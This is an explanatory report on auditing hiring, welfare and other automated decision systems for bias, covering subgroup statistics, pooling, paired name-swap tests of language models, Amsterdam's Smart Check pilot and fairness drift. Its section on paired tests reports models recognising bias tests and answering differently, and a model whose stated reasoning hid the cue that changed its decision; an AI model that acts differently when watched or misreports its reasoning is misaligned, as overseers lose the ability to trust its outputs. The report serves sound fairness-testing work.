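Combinations of traits make the problem worse. If 10 percent of 1,000 applicants are Black, half are women, 10 percent are disabled and these traits are unrelated, there will be about five disabled Black women, too few for any test of their selection rate to show much. The tester should publish the range of gaps that fits the data and combine several hiring rounds for the same job if the tool hasn't changed. The tester should also list groups that are too small to test as "untested", because reporting "no significant difference" would mislead readers.

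### When there are many comparisons

Breaking results down also produces false alarms. If a system is fair, each test still has a 5 percent chance of finding a significant gap, so someone who runs 20 independent tests has a 64 percent chance of at least one false alarm.

The simplest correction, Bonferroni, divides the 5 percent by the number of tests. The less strict Benjamini-Hochberg correction limits the expected share of false alarms among the gaps the tester reports. Both use p-values. A p-value, such as the 16 percent above, is the chance of a gap at least as large as the observed one if there is no real difference.

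Suppose five tests give p-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.028, 0.20 and 0.60. The Bonferroni correction requires a p-value of 0.01 or less, so only the first result is significant. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure compares the p-values, from smallest to largest, with 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05. The third is the last one within its limit, so that result and all those before it are significant.

Impact ratios have a related problem because they compare each group with whichever group did best. If eight groups of 100 people all have a true pass rate of 50 percent, the highest observed rate will be about 57 percent and the lowest about 43 percent by chance, a ratio of about 0.75. This ratio tends to fall as the number of groups grows. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a set of bias tests for language models, therefore corrects for the number of groups.

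How strict the test should be depends on how the result will be used. A regulator about to accuse an employer should correct for multiple comparisons. Before launch, a false alarm only means the operator takes a closer look, while a missed gap could affect thousands of people, so the operator should also investigate large gaps that are no longer statistically significant after the correction.

### How pooling hides bias

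Employers often use one vendor's software for many jobs, and adding the jobs together can hide serious problems. In this invented example, the tool screens applicants for finance and warehouse jobs:

| | White applicants who pass | Black applicants who pass | Lower rate / higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 30 of 100 (30%) | 0.60 |
| Warehousing | 30 of 100 (30%) | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 0.60 |
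| Both | 530 of 1,100 (48%) | 530 of 1,100 (48%) | 1.00 |

Black and white applicants have identical selection rates when the two jobs are pooled, but the tool fails the four-fifths rule in each job, against Black applicants in finance and against white applicants in warehousing. The z-score is about 3.8 in each job, so the gaps are unlikely to be due to chance. The higher selection rate for Black applicants in warehousing does not help a Black applicant who is rejected for a finance job.

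Pooling can also create a gap between groups that doesn't exist within any single job. Suppose 60 percent of applicants in each group pass for one job and 20 percent pass for another. If 800 of 1,000 white applicants choose the first job and 800 of 1,000 Black applicants choose the second, with the rest choosing the other job, the pooled pass rates are 52 percent for white applicants and 28 percent for Black applicants.

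### The pymetrics study

Pooling data hid real disparities at pymetrics, a company whose software screens job applicants using online games. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4,197,168 applications that about 3.4 million people sent to 1,746 positions at 156 employers from December 2018 to December 2022.

Applicants play 12 or 16 games that measure traits such as appetite for risk, processing speed and altruism. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish the gameplay of at least 50 current employees in the role from that of random people in its database. The model scores each applicant from 0 to 1 and recommends those above 0.5. Positions received an average of 2,404 applications, so the researchers think employers were unlikely to consider anyone the software didn't recommend.

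The researchers counted a position as having adverse impact only if a group's impact ratio was below 0.80 and z was at least 1.96.

| Group | Recommended, all positions pooled | Positions tested | With adverse impact | After correction for multiple tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 52.5% | 772 | 17.6% | 10.6% |
| Asian | 53.3% | 883 | 8.5% | 5.3% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 748 | 6.1% | 0.8% |
| White | 58.3% | 877 | 1.9% | 0.5% |

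The lowest pooled ratio is 52.5 / 58.3 = 0.90, which is above the four-fifths threshold. But 82 of the 772 positions had adverse impact on Black applicants, even after the Benjamini-Hochberg correction. Those positions received 26 percent of all applications from Black people. Grouping positions into broad occupations still hid most of the problem, because only architecture and engineering had ratios below 0.80.

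Bommasani and colleagues also combined race with sex. After correction, they found adverse impact on Black women in 8.5 percent of the positions tested and on Black men in 9.7 percent. These positions received 44 percent of Black women's applications and 35 percent of Black men's, compared with 26 percent for all Black applicants. Part of the increase may arise because combining race and sex creates more groups, and each group is compared with the most successful one.

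If the software had recommended Black and Asian applicants for the affected positions at the same rate as the most selected group, about 40,000 more of their applications would have advanced. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), a summary by the researchers, goes too far in concluding that such tools "increase racial bias", because the study can't show how many of these applicants would have advanced without the software.

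These disparities appeared even though pymetrics had tried to prevent them. The company aims to remove bias from each model it builds, and in a study it funded, outside researchers found that the seven models they inspected were trained with limits on adverse impact. The company's own published analysis, which pooled the positions, found no disparity that would draw scrutiny. Sarah Bana, who co-wrote the study that found the disparities, told Smith (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture in Hiring*, that she had expected an example of best practice. She guesses that behaviour in the games acts as a proxy for race, and notes that the models learn from each employer's current staff, who may not be very diverse. The company's owner, Harver, did not respond to a request for comment, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’*.

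The study has several limits:

- About 60 percent of applicants had no recorded race. The researchers expect that this makes their count of affected people too low. But, as with any voluntary question, the share of positions with adverse impact could be wrong in either direction.
- The researchers left out positions where fewer than 30 applicants had stated their race.
- The data come from one vendor that uses games, so the results may not apply to software that reads résumés.
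- Many applicants were outside the United States, where the four-fifths rule has no legal force.
- The researchers didn't know how well applicants would have done the job, whom the employers finally hired, or whether a less discriminatory model would have worked as well, so the disparities don't prove that any employer broke the law.

The main lesson about pooling still holds, because the pooled and separate results come from the same applicants. The researchers recommend measuring each position separately, but they point out that guidance for New York City's hiring-audit law seems to tell auditors to combine a vendor's data from several employers.

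### Applicants whom every employer rejects

Testing each position separately still misses harm that builds up across employers. Among people who applied to four pymetrics positions, 10 percent received no recommendations from the software. If each application had an independent 42 percent chance of failing, about the average, roughly 3 percent would have received none. Among people who applied to ten positions, 4 percent received none, although only 522 people applied to exactly ten.

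The company stores gameplay results and reuses them for 330 days, and 42 of its models served more than one employer. Someone who applies within that period to two employers that use the same model automatically gets the same score from both.

It is less certain whether sharing a vendor explains the rest. The researchers compared their results with an earlier experiment that sent about 83,000 made-up applications to 108 large US companies, where rejections were no more clustered than chance would predict. But that experiment's designers made the applications about equally appealing. Real applicants differ in ability, and a weak applicant would face repeated rejection even from employers who judged independently. The researchers had no measure of ability that could separate the two explanations.

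The researchers also had pymetrics run 495 of its models on 939 randomly chosen applicants. Every applicant received a recommendation from at least 52 models. However, an applicant would have to apply to about 25 related positions to bring the chance of being rejected by all of them below 0.1 percent, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent. Detecting this pattern requires linking a person's results across employers, which a single employer can't do.

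### Changing only the name

A paired test takes one application, changes a detail that suggests race or sex, and checks whether the decision changes. Economists developed it to test human recruiters. In a 2004 experiment, employers in Boston and Chicago called back applicants with distinctively white names 50 percent more often than otherwise identical applicants with distinctively Black names. The method also works on large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, which some employers now use to read résumés.

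Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave 14 models 24,024 pairs of applications for real entry-level job adverts. Each pair differed only in the name, and the model had to answer yes or no to a phone interview. A standard way to analyse such results, McNemar's test, ignores pairs where both applicants get the same answer. With GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2023, only the white-named applicant got a yes in 953 pairs and only the Black-named one did in 443:

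(|953 − 443| − 1)² / (953 + 443) ≈ 186

A test statistic above 3.84 is significant at the 5 percent level. The gap in callback rates is (953 − 443) / 24,024, or 2.1 percentage points. Pairing makes a gap this small much easier to detect. About 1,000 pairs would give 80 percent power here, while a comparison of unrelated applicants could need about 8,700 in each group if the callback rate were near 50 percent.

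Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black names by 0.4 to 3.0 points, although two of those gaps aren't statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The other four showed no clear gap. GPT-3.5 also favoured men, while ten of the 12 later models tested for sex bias favoured women, one of them by 5.8 points. Gao and colleagues think the reversal is explained by changes in how developers train models after the initial stage. That's plausible, but the study includes only one model from before 2024. A preference for Black or female applicants is also unequal treatment, so a test should look for gaps in both directions.

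The gaps are hard to find in more recent models. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent 40,726 requests to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The models judged job applications, loan applications and emergency patients by giving a rating, answering yes or no, or ranking four candidates. None of the 36 planned comparisons between racial groups was significant after correction.

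A finding of no bias means little unless the test could have detected bias. Vohra and Ravikiran checked whether the test could do so by adding artificial disparities to the rankings. When they added a disparity of 0.50 standard deviations, the test measured 0.48. It could not reliably detect disparities of 0.10 standard deviations or less, so small biases may remain.

Their results also show how easily the test itself can mislead:

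- When a ranking contained four identical applications with different names, the models always declared a tie. They did the same when only a hobby differed. Asked in their own words what such a request was for, they called it a fairness or bias test 89 percent of the time. The researchers therefore relied on rankings that mixed stronger and weaker candidates, which the models rarely recognised as tests.
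- The candidate listed first gained about 0.11 places. This was at least as large as any effect of race in the rankings, so a tester has to shuffle the order.
- In one subset, rewording the instructions seemed to hurt Black applicants. In fact, Black names had ended up on weaker applications in that subset, and the effect vanished when the researchers compared like with like.

### What realistic prompts change

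These studies mostly gave the models short, plain instructions, but an employer's real prompt may describe the company and set strict limits on whom to accept. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) tested whether such details matter, using then-current models including GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Every prompt told the model not to discriminate.

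With simple prompts, the models showed almost no bias. When the researchers added a company's name, location and description of its culture, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, always in favour of Black over white candidates and female over male candidates. For example, the gap in favour of Black candidates grew from 2 to 11 points for Mistral Small, an open model.

The effect was hard to predict. When the prompt included a description of Meta, three leading models favoured Black candidates by 6 to 9 points if the models answered only yes or no. The gap disappeared when the models had to explain their reasoning first, and it returned when the prompt limited them to accepting the top 10 percent of candidates. Removing the phrases about diversity from Meta's description made little difference.

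Reading the models' explanations didn't reveal the problem either. For 63 résumés, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the researchers changed only the cue for race or sex, but its reasoning never mentioned either.

Karvonen and Marks tested older models with detailed prompts, and Vohra and Ravikiran later tested newer models with minimal ones. The later result therefore doesn't show that realistic prompts are now safe. An employer should run the paired test with the exact prompt, job description and answer format it plans to use, and run it again if any of these change.

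### What paired tests miss

A name is an imprecise cue for race because it can also suggest class or competence. *FairFund-Bench* (2026), a bias test that uses charity appeals, tried to limit this problem by choosing 40 full names from 533 that people had rated. The chosen names clearly suggested a race but had similar ratings for competence and hard work. A name can also be too weak a cue, and if a model doesn't detect it, the test will find no bias even if the model is biased.

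Real applications reveal identity through more than names. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) recounts that Amazon's internal recruiting tool learned to penalise résumés containing the word "women's". A test that changed only first names could have missed this. When Karvonen and Marks replaced names with membership of a college's alumni network, some models favoured candidates linked to historically Black colleges. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites a study of nine models in which the ordinary prose of résumés still revealed identity after identifying details were removed.

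The result of a bias test can also depend on which output the tester checks. In *Before a Human Reads the Name* (2026), Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues made 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés, changing the name, title, pronouns, affiliations and some descriptive words. Acting as either a regular or a senior recruiter, five models, mostly older ones, estimated a salary, suggested jobs and wrote a short recommendation. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average salary estimate was 1 to 3 percent higher for the male versions. The suggested jobs differed only slightly in how managerial they were, but the recommendations for women used warmer words and fewer words suggesting drive or competence.

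Part of the salary gap came from descriptive words, such as "decisive" in the male versions and "empathetic" in the female ones. When Keita and colleagues used the same words for both, the name, title and pronouns still raised men's salary estimates in three of four models acting as a regular recruiter, but in only one of four acting as a senior expert. Changing several cues at once makes the application more realistic, but testers then need a follow-up test like this one to tell which cue caused the gap.

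Averages can hide bias as well. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) looks for it in the résumé summaries that a model writes for a later stage of screening, where a few extreme differences may matter even if the average summary treats groups alike. Developers may also give less attention to traits other than race and sex. *Institutional Prestige as Geographic Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that models still favour applicants from prestigious schools in hiring, even where developers have reduced bias on those two traits.

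A paired test's main weakness is that it can miss disparate impact, because it changes only a cue such as a name, while groups of real applicants also differ in schooling, work history and much else. The pymetrics software never received a name, so a tester would have had nothing to swap and could have found disparate impact only by comparing selection rates. An operator should run a paired test and compare selection rates for any system that reads résumés. If the system passes the paired test but selects Black applicants at a far lower rate, the operator should find which parts of the application, such as the college or a break in employment, produce the difference, and check whether the job requires considering them.

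## Trying the system on live cases: the Amsterdam welfare pilot

Tests before launch use past or invented cases, but later applicants may differ from those cases, and staff may use the scores in ways nobody planned for. An operator can check for both problems in two stages. In a silent run, also called shadow mode, the system scores real cases as they arrive, but the people deciding those cases never see the scores. In a limited pilot, the scores do affect people, so the operator should cap the number of cases and write down beforehand what result would end the pilot.

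### What a silent run can catch

*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model at a Toronto children's hospital that uses ultrasound images to predict which infants with swollen kidneys will need surgery. The model was measured by its AUC, the chance that it scores a random case that needs surgery above a random case that doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Its AUC was 0.90 on images held back from the original data. In a silent run in late 2020, its AUC was 0.50, and it marked all 523 kidneys as needing surgery. No patients were harmed, because the doctors never saw the predictions.

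The new patients were younger and more of the affected kidneys were on the right, but adjusting for age and side barely helped. Most of the problem came from a difference in file format that a test on the old images could not have revealed. The training images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs, and saving the new ones as JPEGs raised the AUC to 0.85.

After retraining the model, the researchers compared groups in a second silent run. The model found 97 percent of the boys' kidneys that needed surgery and 100 percent of the girls'. Only six of the girls' kidneys needed surgery, so the 100 percent figure is very weak evidence of how well the model works for girls.

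A silent run can't show how staff will respond to the scores. *TRIAGE*, a paper on evaluating medical AI, points to live trials that measure how the output changes doctors' decisions. A silent run also requires knowing the outcomes. The hospital learned them by waiting to see who had surgery, but a welfare office investigates only some applicants. *AI as an intervention* suggests measuring an early outcome correlated with the one that matters. For a welfare office, this could be an expert's second look at the file. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of research on medical AI, found that silent runs vary widely and have no standard method, so operators will have to work out many of these details themselves.

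### How Smart Check worked

Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019. Caseworkers were reading every welfare application and sending suspicious ones to investigators, who could demand bank records or visit people's homes. More than half of those investigations found nothing wrong, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city wanted the software to take over the first screening, investigate fewer people and find more errors among them. It projected savings of €2.4 million a year.

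The model used 15 features, including an applicant's assets, any earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file. The developers left out sex, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. They chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that makes it relatively easy to see how each feature affects a score. They trained it on about 3,400 past investigations, using the label "investigation-worthy". The model flagged any application that scored above 0.56.

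According to the Algorithm Register, an enforcement employee checked whether a flagged application merited investigation before any home visit. A second employee then investigated, and a third, from another department, decided on the benefit.

The city decided that a fair model would wrongly flag the same share of every group:

wrongly flagged share = people wrongly flagged / everyone in the group

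Amsterdam wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. Its measure is also easier to calculate than the false positive rate, because it requires outcomes only for the people the model flags.

### The first model's results

The first trial, which the city called a "pre-pilot", was close to a silent run. The city ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and experts re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14 percent more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

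Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives fuller figures for the first model, based on totals that the city calculated for the journalists:

| | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants | Worse for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, out of everyone | 53.04% | 34.58% | Non-Dutch |
| Wrongly flagged, out of everyone (the city's measure) | 17.68% | 13.70% | Non-Dutch |
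| Wrongly flagged, out of those not worth investigating (false positive rate) | 43.88% | 25.86% | Non-Dutch |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 33.33% | 39.60% | Dutch |

Among applicants with nothing worth investigating, non-Dutch applicants were 1.7 times as likely as Dutch applicants to be flagged. But a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be a mistake, so someone who looked only at the last row would conclude that the model was biased against Dutch people. The city rejected that measure as too narrowly concerned with efficiency.

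The table also shows a weakness in the city's measure. Dividing the second row by the third shows that about 40 percent of the non-Dutch applicants and 53 percent of the Dutch ones had nothing worth investigating. The recorded base rates were therefore about 60 and 47 percent, too far apart for all four measures to be equal in any useful model. If the city had cut the wrongly flagged share for non-Dutch applicants to 13.70 percent, the same as for Dutch applicants, the model would have been fair by the city's measure. But a non-Dutch applicant with nothing to investigate would still have had a 34 percent chance of being flagged, compared with 26 percent for a Dutch one.

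### Reweighting, and the decision to go ahead

The city tried to fix the model by reweighting its training data, so that some past cases counted for more than others. Among people labelled investigation-worthy, it gave more weight to those with a Western nationality and less to those with a non-Western one. Among everyone else, it did the reverse. The model never received an applicant's nationality, so the new weights could only work by weakening the link between the investigation-worthy label and features more common among non-Western applicants.

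This seemed to work. The model now wrongly flagged almost equal shares of Western and non-Western applicants, and in internal tests it was 20 percent more accurate than caseworkers. But the city had corrected only for nationality, and the gap between men and women remained. The gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants in the share of flags that were wrong grew substantially. The disparity also grew for full-time parents, whom the first model had already wrongly flagged more often than other people. The city didn't notice this because it hadn't compared applicants with and without children in its bias analysis.

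It also seems to have tested the new model on the same applications that had exposed the problem. That showed the correction worked on those applications, but not that it would work on new ones.

The Participation Council, an advisory body that included welfare recipients, first heard about the plan in late 2021. The city dropped age and several other variables in response to its objections, but in March 2022 the council still called for an end to the project. It argued that processing everyone's data was disproportionate when only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent. The city's data protection officer, its personal data commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project, and it went ahead.

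### The pilot

According to Lighthouse Reports, the pilot ran from June to August 2023, though the city's own pages list an April start. The model scored nearly 1,600 real applications, and this time a flag could lead to an investigation.

The gaps reversed. Women were now 22 percent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely than non-Dutch ones. The number of investigations rose, although the system was meant to reduce it, and the chance that an investigation found something barely changed.

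openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, gives a kinder account, in which the model appeared to do better than the old method and produced fewer false positives. It adds that the bias analysis was inconclusive. The journalists' account is more convincing on the number of investigations, because they published the underlying totals and the platform gives no figures.

In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible, stopped the project. According to the platform, he did so because the city could not be certain of meeting its condition that the model must not discriminate unintentionally. The city council agreed the following April.

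That stopping condition was strict but badly defined, since no test of 1,600 applications can prove that a system doesn't discriminate. A better rule would set the largest acceptable gap and state what happens if the result is unclear. Amsterdam's version did have the strength of putting the burden of proof on the system, so an inconclusive result was enough to end the pilot.

### What probably went wrong

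The extra investigations are the easiest part to explain. More than half of the training cases were labelled investigation-worthy, whereas caseworkers in practice flagged only about 7 percent of people. A model trained on such data will give scores that are far too high for ordinary applicants. Suppose that half of the training cases and 7 percent of real applicants merit investigation, and that the two sets of people are otherwise alike. The odds behind each score then have to shrink by the same proportion as the overall odds:

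odds at the threshold = 0.56/0.44 × 0.07/0.93 ≈ 0.096

That is a probability of about 9 percent. The city would have been flagging people with a 9 percent chance of meriting investigation, while their scores put the chance above 50 percent. To flag only people with a real chance of at least 56 percent, it would have needed a threshold of about 0.94. These numbers are illustrative, but Lighthouse Reports also concluded that the threshold was too low and would have been easy to raise.

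The reversal of the gaps is harder to explain. The reweighting may have overcorrected when the city used the model on new applicants, which could account for the change in the nationality gap. But the gap between men and women also reversed, and the city never reweighted by sex.

The labels were also unreliable. The city admitted that deciding what counted as "investigation-worthy" was partly subjective, so any bias in those judgements could have carried over into both the model and its tests.

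Chance may explain much of the gap between women and men. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 80 of the 800 men and 98 of the 800 women (about 22 percent more), the z-score would be only 1.4, short of the usual 1.96. With groups of that size, a 22 percent gap would be significant only if the model had wrongly flagged about 18 percent of men or more. That seems high, given that caseworkers flagged only about 7 percent of people in total, rightly or wrongly. So the pilot may not have uncovered a new bias against women, but it also gave the city no good reason to believe that the model was fair. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, told the journalists that the city could not "definitely" say that "this is not discriminating".

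The journalists' analysis has limits too. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so the journalists had to trust the city's totals. When the city reran parts of its analysis, it couldn't exactly reproduce its earlier results.

### The caseworkers it was meant to replace

Before the pilot, the city also tested its caseworkers for bias, which is unusual. They were more likely to wrongly investigate women than men, and Dutch people than non-Dutch people. The first model had the opposite bias on both counts. An operator that tests only the software could reject a model for a gap smaller than its own staff's, or accept one without noticing that it harms people whom the staff had treated well.

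The pilot's gaps were in the same direction as the caseworkers'. This could be a coincidence, or some of the pattern may have come from the applications themselves or from how investigators judged them, and would have appeared whether the system or caseworkers did the screening.

The pilot couldn't show whether the model did better or worse than caseworkers because, according to Lighthouse Reports, the model had completely replaced their screening. Any comparison therefore has to rely on caseworkers' results from another period, when the applicants may have been different. The Pulitzer Center article says that a human reviewed the same applications at the same time. Both accounts could be true, since the register describes staff checking applications that the model had already labelled. Such a check can protect an applicant from a wrong flag, but it doesn't show what a caseworker would have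 decided without the model.

The city could have kept the comparison between caseworkers and the model by randomly sending half of the applications to each. With about 800 applications in each half, only large differences would have been clear, so the pilot would have had to run longer. Investigators would also have needed to check a random sample of people neither method had flagged, to find out whom each had missed.

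### What people concluded

De Koning and some of his colleagues saw the pilot as a reason to continue, and wanted about another year to test and improve the model. The view that the safeguards worked has some merit, because Amsterdam stopped after a few months and about 1,600 applications, while Rotterdam used its model for about four years. Amsterdam spent an estimated €500,000 on the effort, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

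But the safeguards the city had relied on before the pilot (the assessments, the outside approvals and the bias test after reweighting) had all suggested that the model was ready. The city learned otherwise only by trying it on real people, some of whom presumably went through needless investigations as a result. A silent run on new applications, with experts re-examining the flagged files, could have revealed the excess flags and the reversed gaps without affecting anyone.

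Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, thinks it should never have built the system. Before the pilot, he warned that balancing the results by nationality could leave hard-to-detect bias against smaller groups, such as migrant women. In November 2023 he told the city that the model carried an unavoidable risk of automating unequal treatment, and that nobody had shown it was useful enough to justify that risk. He has asked why the city doesn't build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but haven't applied.

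One failed pilot can't prove that every such system will fail. This model had a badly chosen threshold and a vague label, and a better team might fix both. The proportionality argument is stronger because it doesn't depend on the bias results. Even a perfectly balanced model would have processed everyone's data to find a small number of errors, and whether that is acceptable is a political question. Elisabeth IJmker, a city council member, complained that officials had told the council about the pilot only in the month it was due to start, without asking for a vote.

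Algorithm Audit takes a middle position. Its advice, *Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering* (El Aazani, Dechesne and colleagues, 2023), accepts the profiling of welfare recipients, but only under strict conditions. According to the Pulitzer Center article, one condition is that the system must not use protected traits such as sex.

Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city, said the city would not use AI to evaluate welfare applications again: "Niente, zero, nada." Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, pointed out that dropping AI was also a choice, because it returned applicants to a process that the city's own analysis had found biased. The city promised a report on bias among its caseworkers but had postponed it several times by mid-2025. It did plan one useful test, which Groot Wassink announced in Gemeente Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie 780 van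 het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, a 2024 letter to the city council. The pilot would add random checks to the ones staff start because something looks suspicious. If staff suspect one group too readily, their checks on that group should find problems less often than their checks on others, and the random checks would show how common problems are in each group.

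## Monitoring for bias after launch

A system can pass every test before launch and still become unfair later. Fairness drift is when the gap between groups shifts over time, and it can happen even if nobody changes the system.

The people a system scores may change, for example because a lender's new advertising attracts younger applicants. Conditions outside the system may change too. Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, describe a sepsis model that produced 43 percent more alerts in the early months of the coronavirus pandemic, which led to its temporary shutdown. Staff may also start using the system differently. Caseworkers who read every file in the first month may, by the sixth, accept scores without reading the files, perhaps only for some kinds of applicant. The system's own decisions can also alter the data that people later use to retrain or test it.

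### Feedback loops

Suppose a city has two districts, North and South, with 100 crimes a week each. It has ten patrols, and each one records 5 percent of the crime in its district. Police used to patrol North more heavily, so past records show 60 percent of crime there. Software therefore sends six patrols to North, which record 30 crimes, and four to South, which record 20. The new records show the same 60 to 40 split, so the software repeats the allocation, and new data will never correct the error.

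The error grows if police move one patrol each week to the district with more recorded crime:

| Week | Patrols in North | Patrols in South | Crimes recorded in North | Crimes recorded in South | North's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 4 | 30 | 20 | 60% |
| 2 | 7 | 3 | 35 | 15 | 70% |
| 3 | 8 | 2 | 40 | 10 | 80% |
| 4 | 9 | 1 | 45 | 5 | 90% |

An auditor who compared the predictions with police records would think the software was working well, because both show more crime in North. Dividing the recorded crimes by the number of patrols gives five per patrol each week in both districts, which shows that North has more recorded crime because it has more patrols. Real data would be messier, so the city should also use a source that doesn't depend on where police go, such as a survey of victims.

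Decisions can also change the outcomes a system is meant to predict. Mishler and Dalmasso (2022), in *Fair When Trained, Unfair When Deployed*, simulate software that predicts whether loan applicants will become homeowners. Getting the loan multiplies the odds of becoming one by ten. At first, lenders approve 30 percent of low-income applicants in each of two groups, one poorer than the other, and about 55 percent of the software's predictions that an applicant won't become a homeowner are correct. Loan officers then decide to help the poorer group and approve 90 percent of its low-income applicants. Most of them buy homes, so only about 24 percent of these negative predictions are now correct for the poorer group, while the figure for the other group stays at 55 percent.

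The software looks less fair here because the loans worked. Mishler and Dalmasso recommend comparing predictions with what would have happened without the intervention. This avoids the problem in principle, but it requires estimating those outcomes.

### When base rates shift

A change in base rates after launch can affect some fairness measures but not others. Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, consider a hospital model that predicts a disease that has become more common in one group. Within each group, the model's input data has the same distribution as before for patients with the disease, and likewise for patients without it. They prove that equalized odds does not change under these conditions, while demographic parity and predictive parity can.

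In this example, the disease becomes twice as common in group B:

| | A | B before | B after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have the disease | 20% | 20% | 40% |
| Flagged, among people with the disease | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Flagged, among people without it | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Flagged, among everyone | 20% | 20% | 30% |
| Flags that are correct | 60% | 60% | 80% |

The model's chances of flagging a sick person and a healthy person in B haven't changed, so its error rates stay the same. It flags more people in B because more of them are sick. B's selection rate is now 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 30 percent, so demographic parity no longer holds. Asiaee and Aryan also prove that a useful system can't satisfy demographic parity both before and after a shift unless the groups' base rates move in exactly the right proportion. If the groups have equal error rates, their base rates must change by the same number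 of percentage points.

The result depends on the distribution of input data staying the same for patients with the same outcome in the same group, and in practice it may not. Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, trained a model on photographs of skin conditions from US patients and tested it on patients in Colombia. The largest gap in accuracy between age groups rose from 1.05 to 12.86 percentage points. The Colombian patients were older, and their mix of conditions and images also differed. Moving to another country is a bigger change than most systems face, but the researchers also found that a model trained in a hospital's general intensive care units had a gap between the sexes of 2.7 points in the hospital's cardiac units, compared with 1 point in the general units.

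Mishler and Dalmasso's simulation shows the reverse of the disease example. The software's selection rates stay the same, but changes in how staff make decisions can alter its predictive values and error rates. An operator that monitors only one kind of measure could therefore miss a serious change.

### Property values in a moving market

In Cook County, Illinois, a gap between groups changed while the assessed home values in force all stayed the same. The county taxes homes according to their assessed value and reassesses a third of its territory each year, so each value normally lasts three years. The old method, which combined simple regressions with manual adjustments, overvalued cheap homes relative to expensive ones, so owners of cheap homes paid tax at a higher effective rate. A new assessor introduced a machine-learning model in Chicago in 2021, the northern suburbs in 2022 and the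 southern suburbs in 2023.

Liu (2026), in *Fairness Drift*, compared assessed values with sale prices. The main measure is a slope that describes how the ratio of assessed value to price changes as the price rises. A fair system would have a slope of zero. Chicago's was −0.43 in 2020, which means the ratio was about 26 percent lower for a home that sold for twice as much as another. To isolate the effect of the new model, Liu compared the change in each area's slope with the change over the same period in areas where the model was not yet in use.

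| Area | Slope before the new model | Effect of the new model on the slope | Average error before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago | −0.43 | +0.22 | 40.0% and 28.0% |
| Northern suburbs | About half as steep as Chicago's | No meaningful change | 17.1% and 15.9% |
| Southern suburbs | About −0.36 | −0.01 | 26.7% and about the same |

The new model removed about half the unfairness in Chicago. Liu estimates that it saves the owner of a $200,000 home there about $660 a year in tax relative to the owner of a home worth about $543,000. There was little unfairness to correct in the north.

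Assessments in the southern suburbs were as unfair as Chicago's in 2017, with a slope of −0.46. Between 2017 and 2022, prices nearly doubled in the cheapest fifth of neighbourhoods and rose by about a quarter in the most expensive fifth. Assessed values stayed fixed, so they became a smaller share of what cheap homes were worth, which moved the slope to −0.38 before the county reassessed any homes. In 2023, when the new model arrived, prices stalled in the neighbourhoods where they had been rising fastest, so the model's values were too high there. In Chicago, prices in similar neighbourhoods kept rising, and the same model undervalued homes there.

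This evidence comes from one county, and the Chicago result is only moderately strong statistically (p = 0.03 or 0.08, depending on the specification). The drift in the south is easier to trust because the assessed values were fixed and only the prices moved. The drift helped the owners of cheap homes this time, but it would have hurt them if prices in cheap neighbourhoods had slumped.

Liu argues that changes in the market, rather than a fixed schedule, should trigger audits. New York City requires a bias audit of hiring software every year, and the EU requires a new assessment of a high-risk system when someone substantially modifies it. A change in the market alone would not trigger a test under either rule. The EU also requires developers to collect performance data after launch but doesn't specify what should prompt a review.

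### Ten years of surgery

Davis and colleagues studied drift using 1.74 million operations at US veterans' hospitals. They trained three models on 2013 data to predict whether a patient would die, return to hospital unexpectedly or develop pneumonia within 30 days. They checked the models every quarter from 2014 to 2023, comparing Black with white patients and women with men.

The researchers tested each model in two versions. They left one alone and recalibrated the other whenever its predicted risks became less accurate for patients as a whole. They updated the death model twice, the pneumonia model four times and the readmission model six times. Updating had mixed effects on the gaps:

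| Gap | Model left alone | Model updated |
|---|---|---|
| Readmission accuracy, by race | Stable | Stable |
| Pneumonia accuracy, by race | Widened | Still widened, though both groups' accuracy improved |
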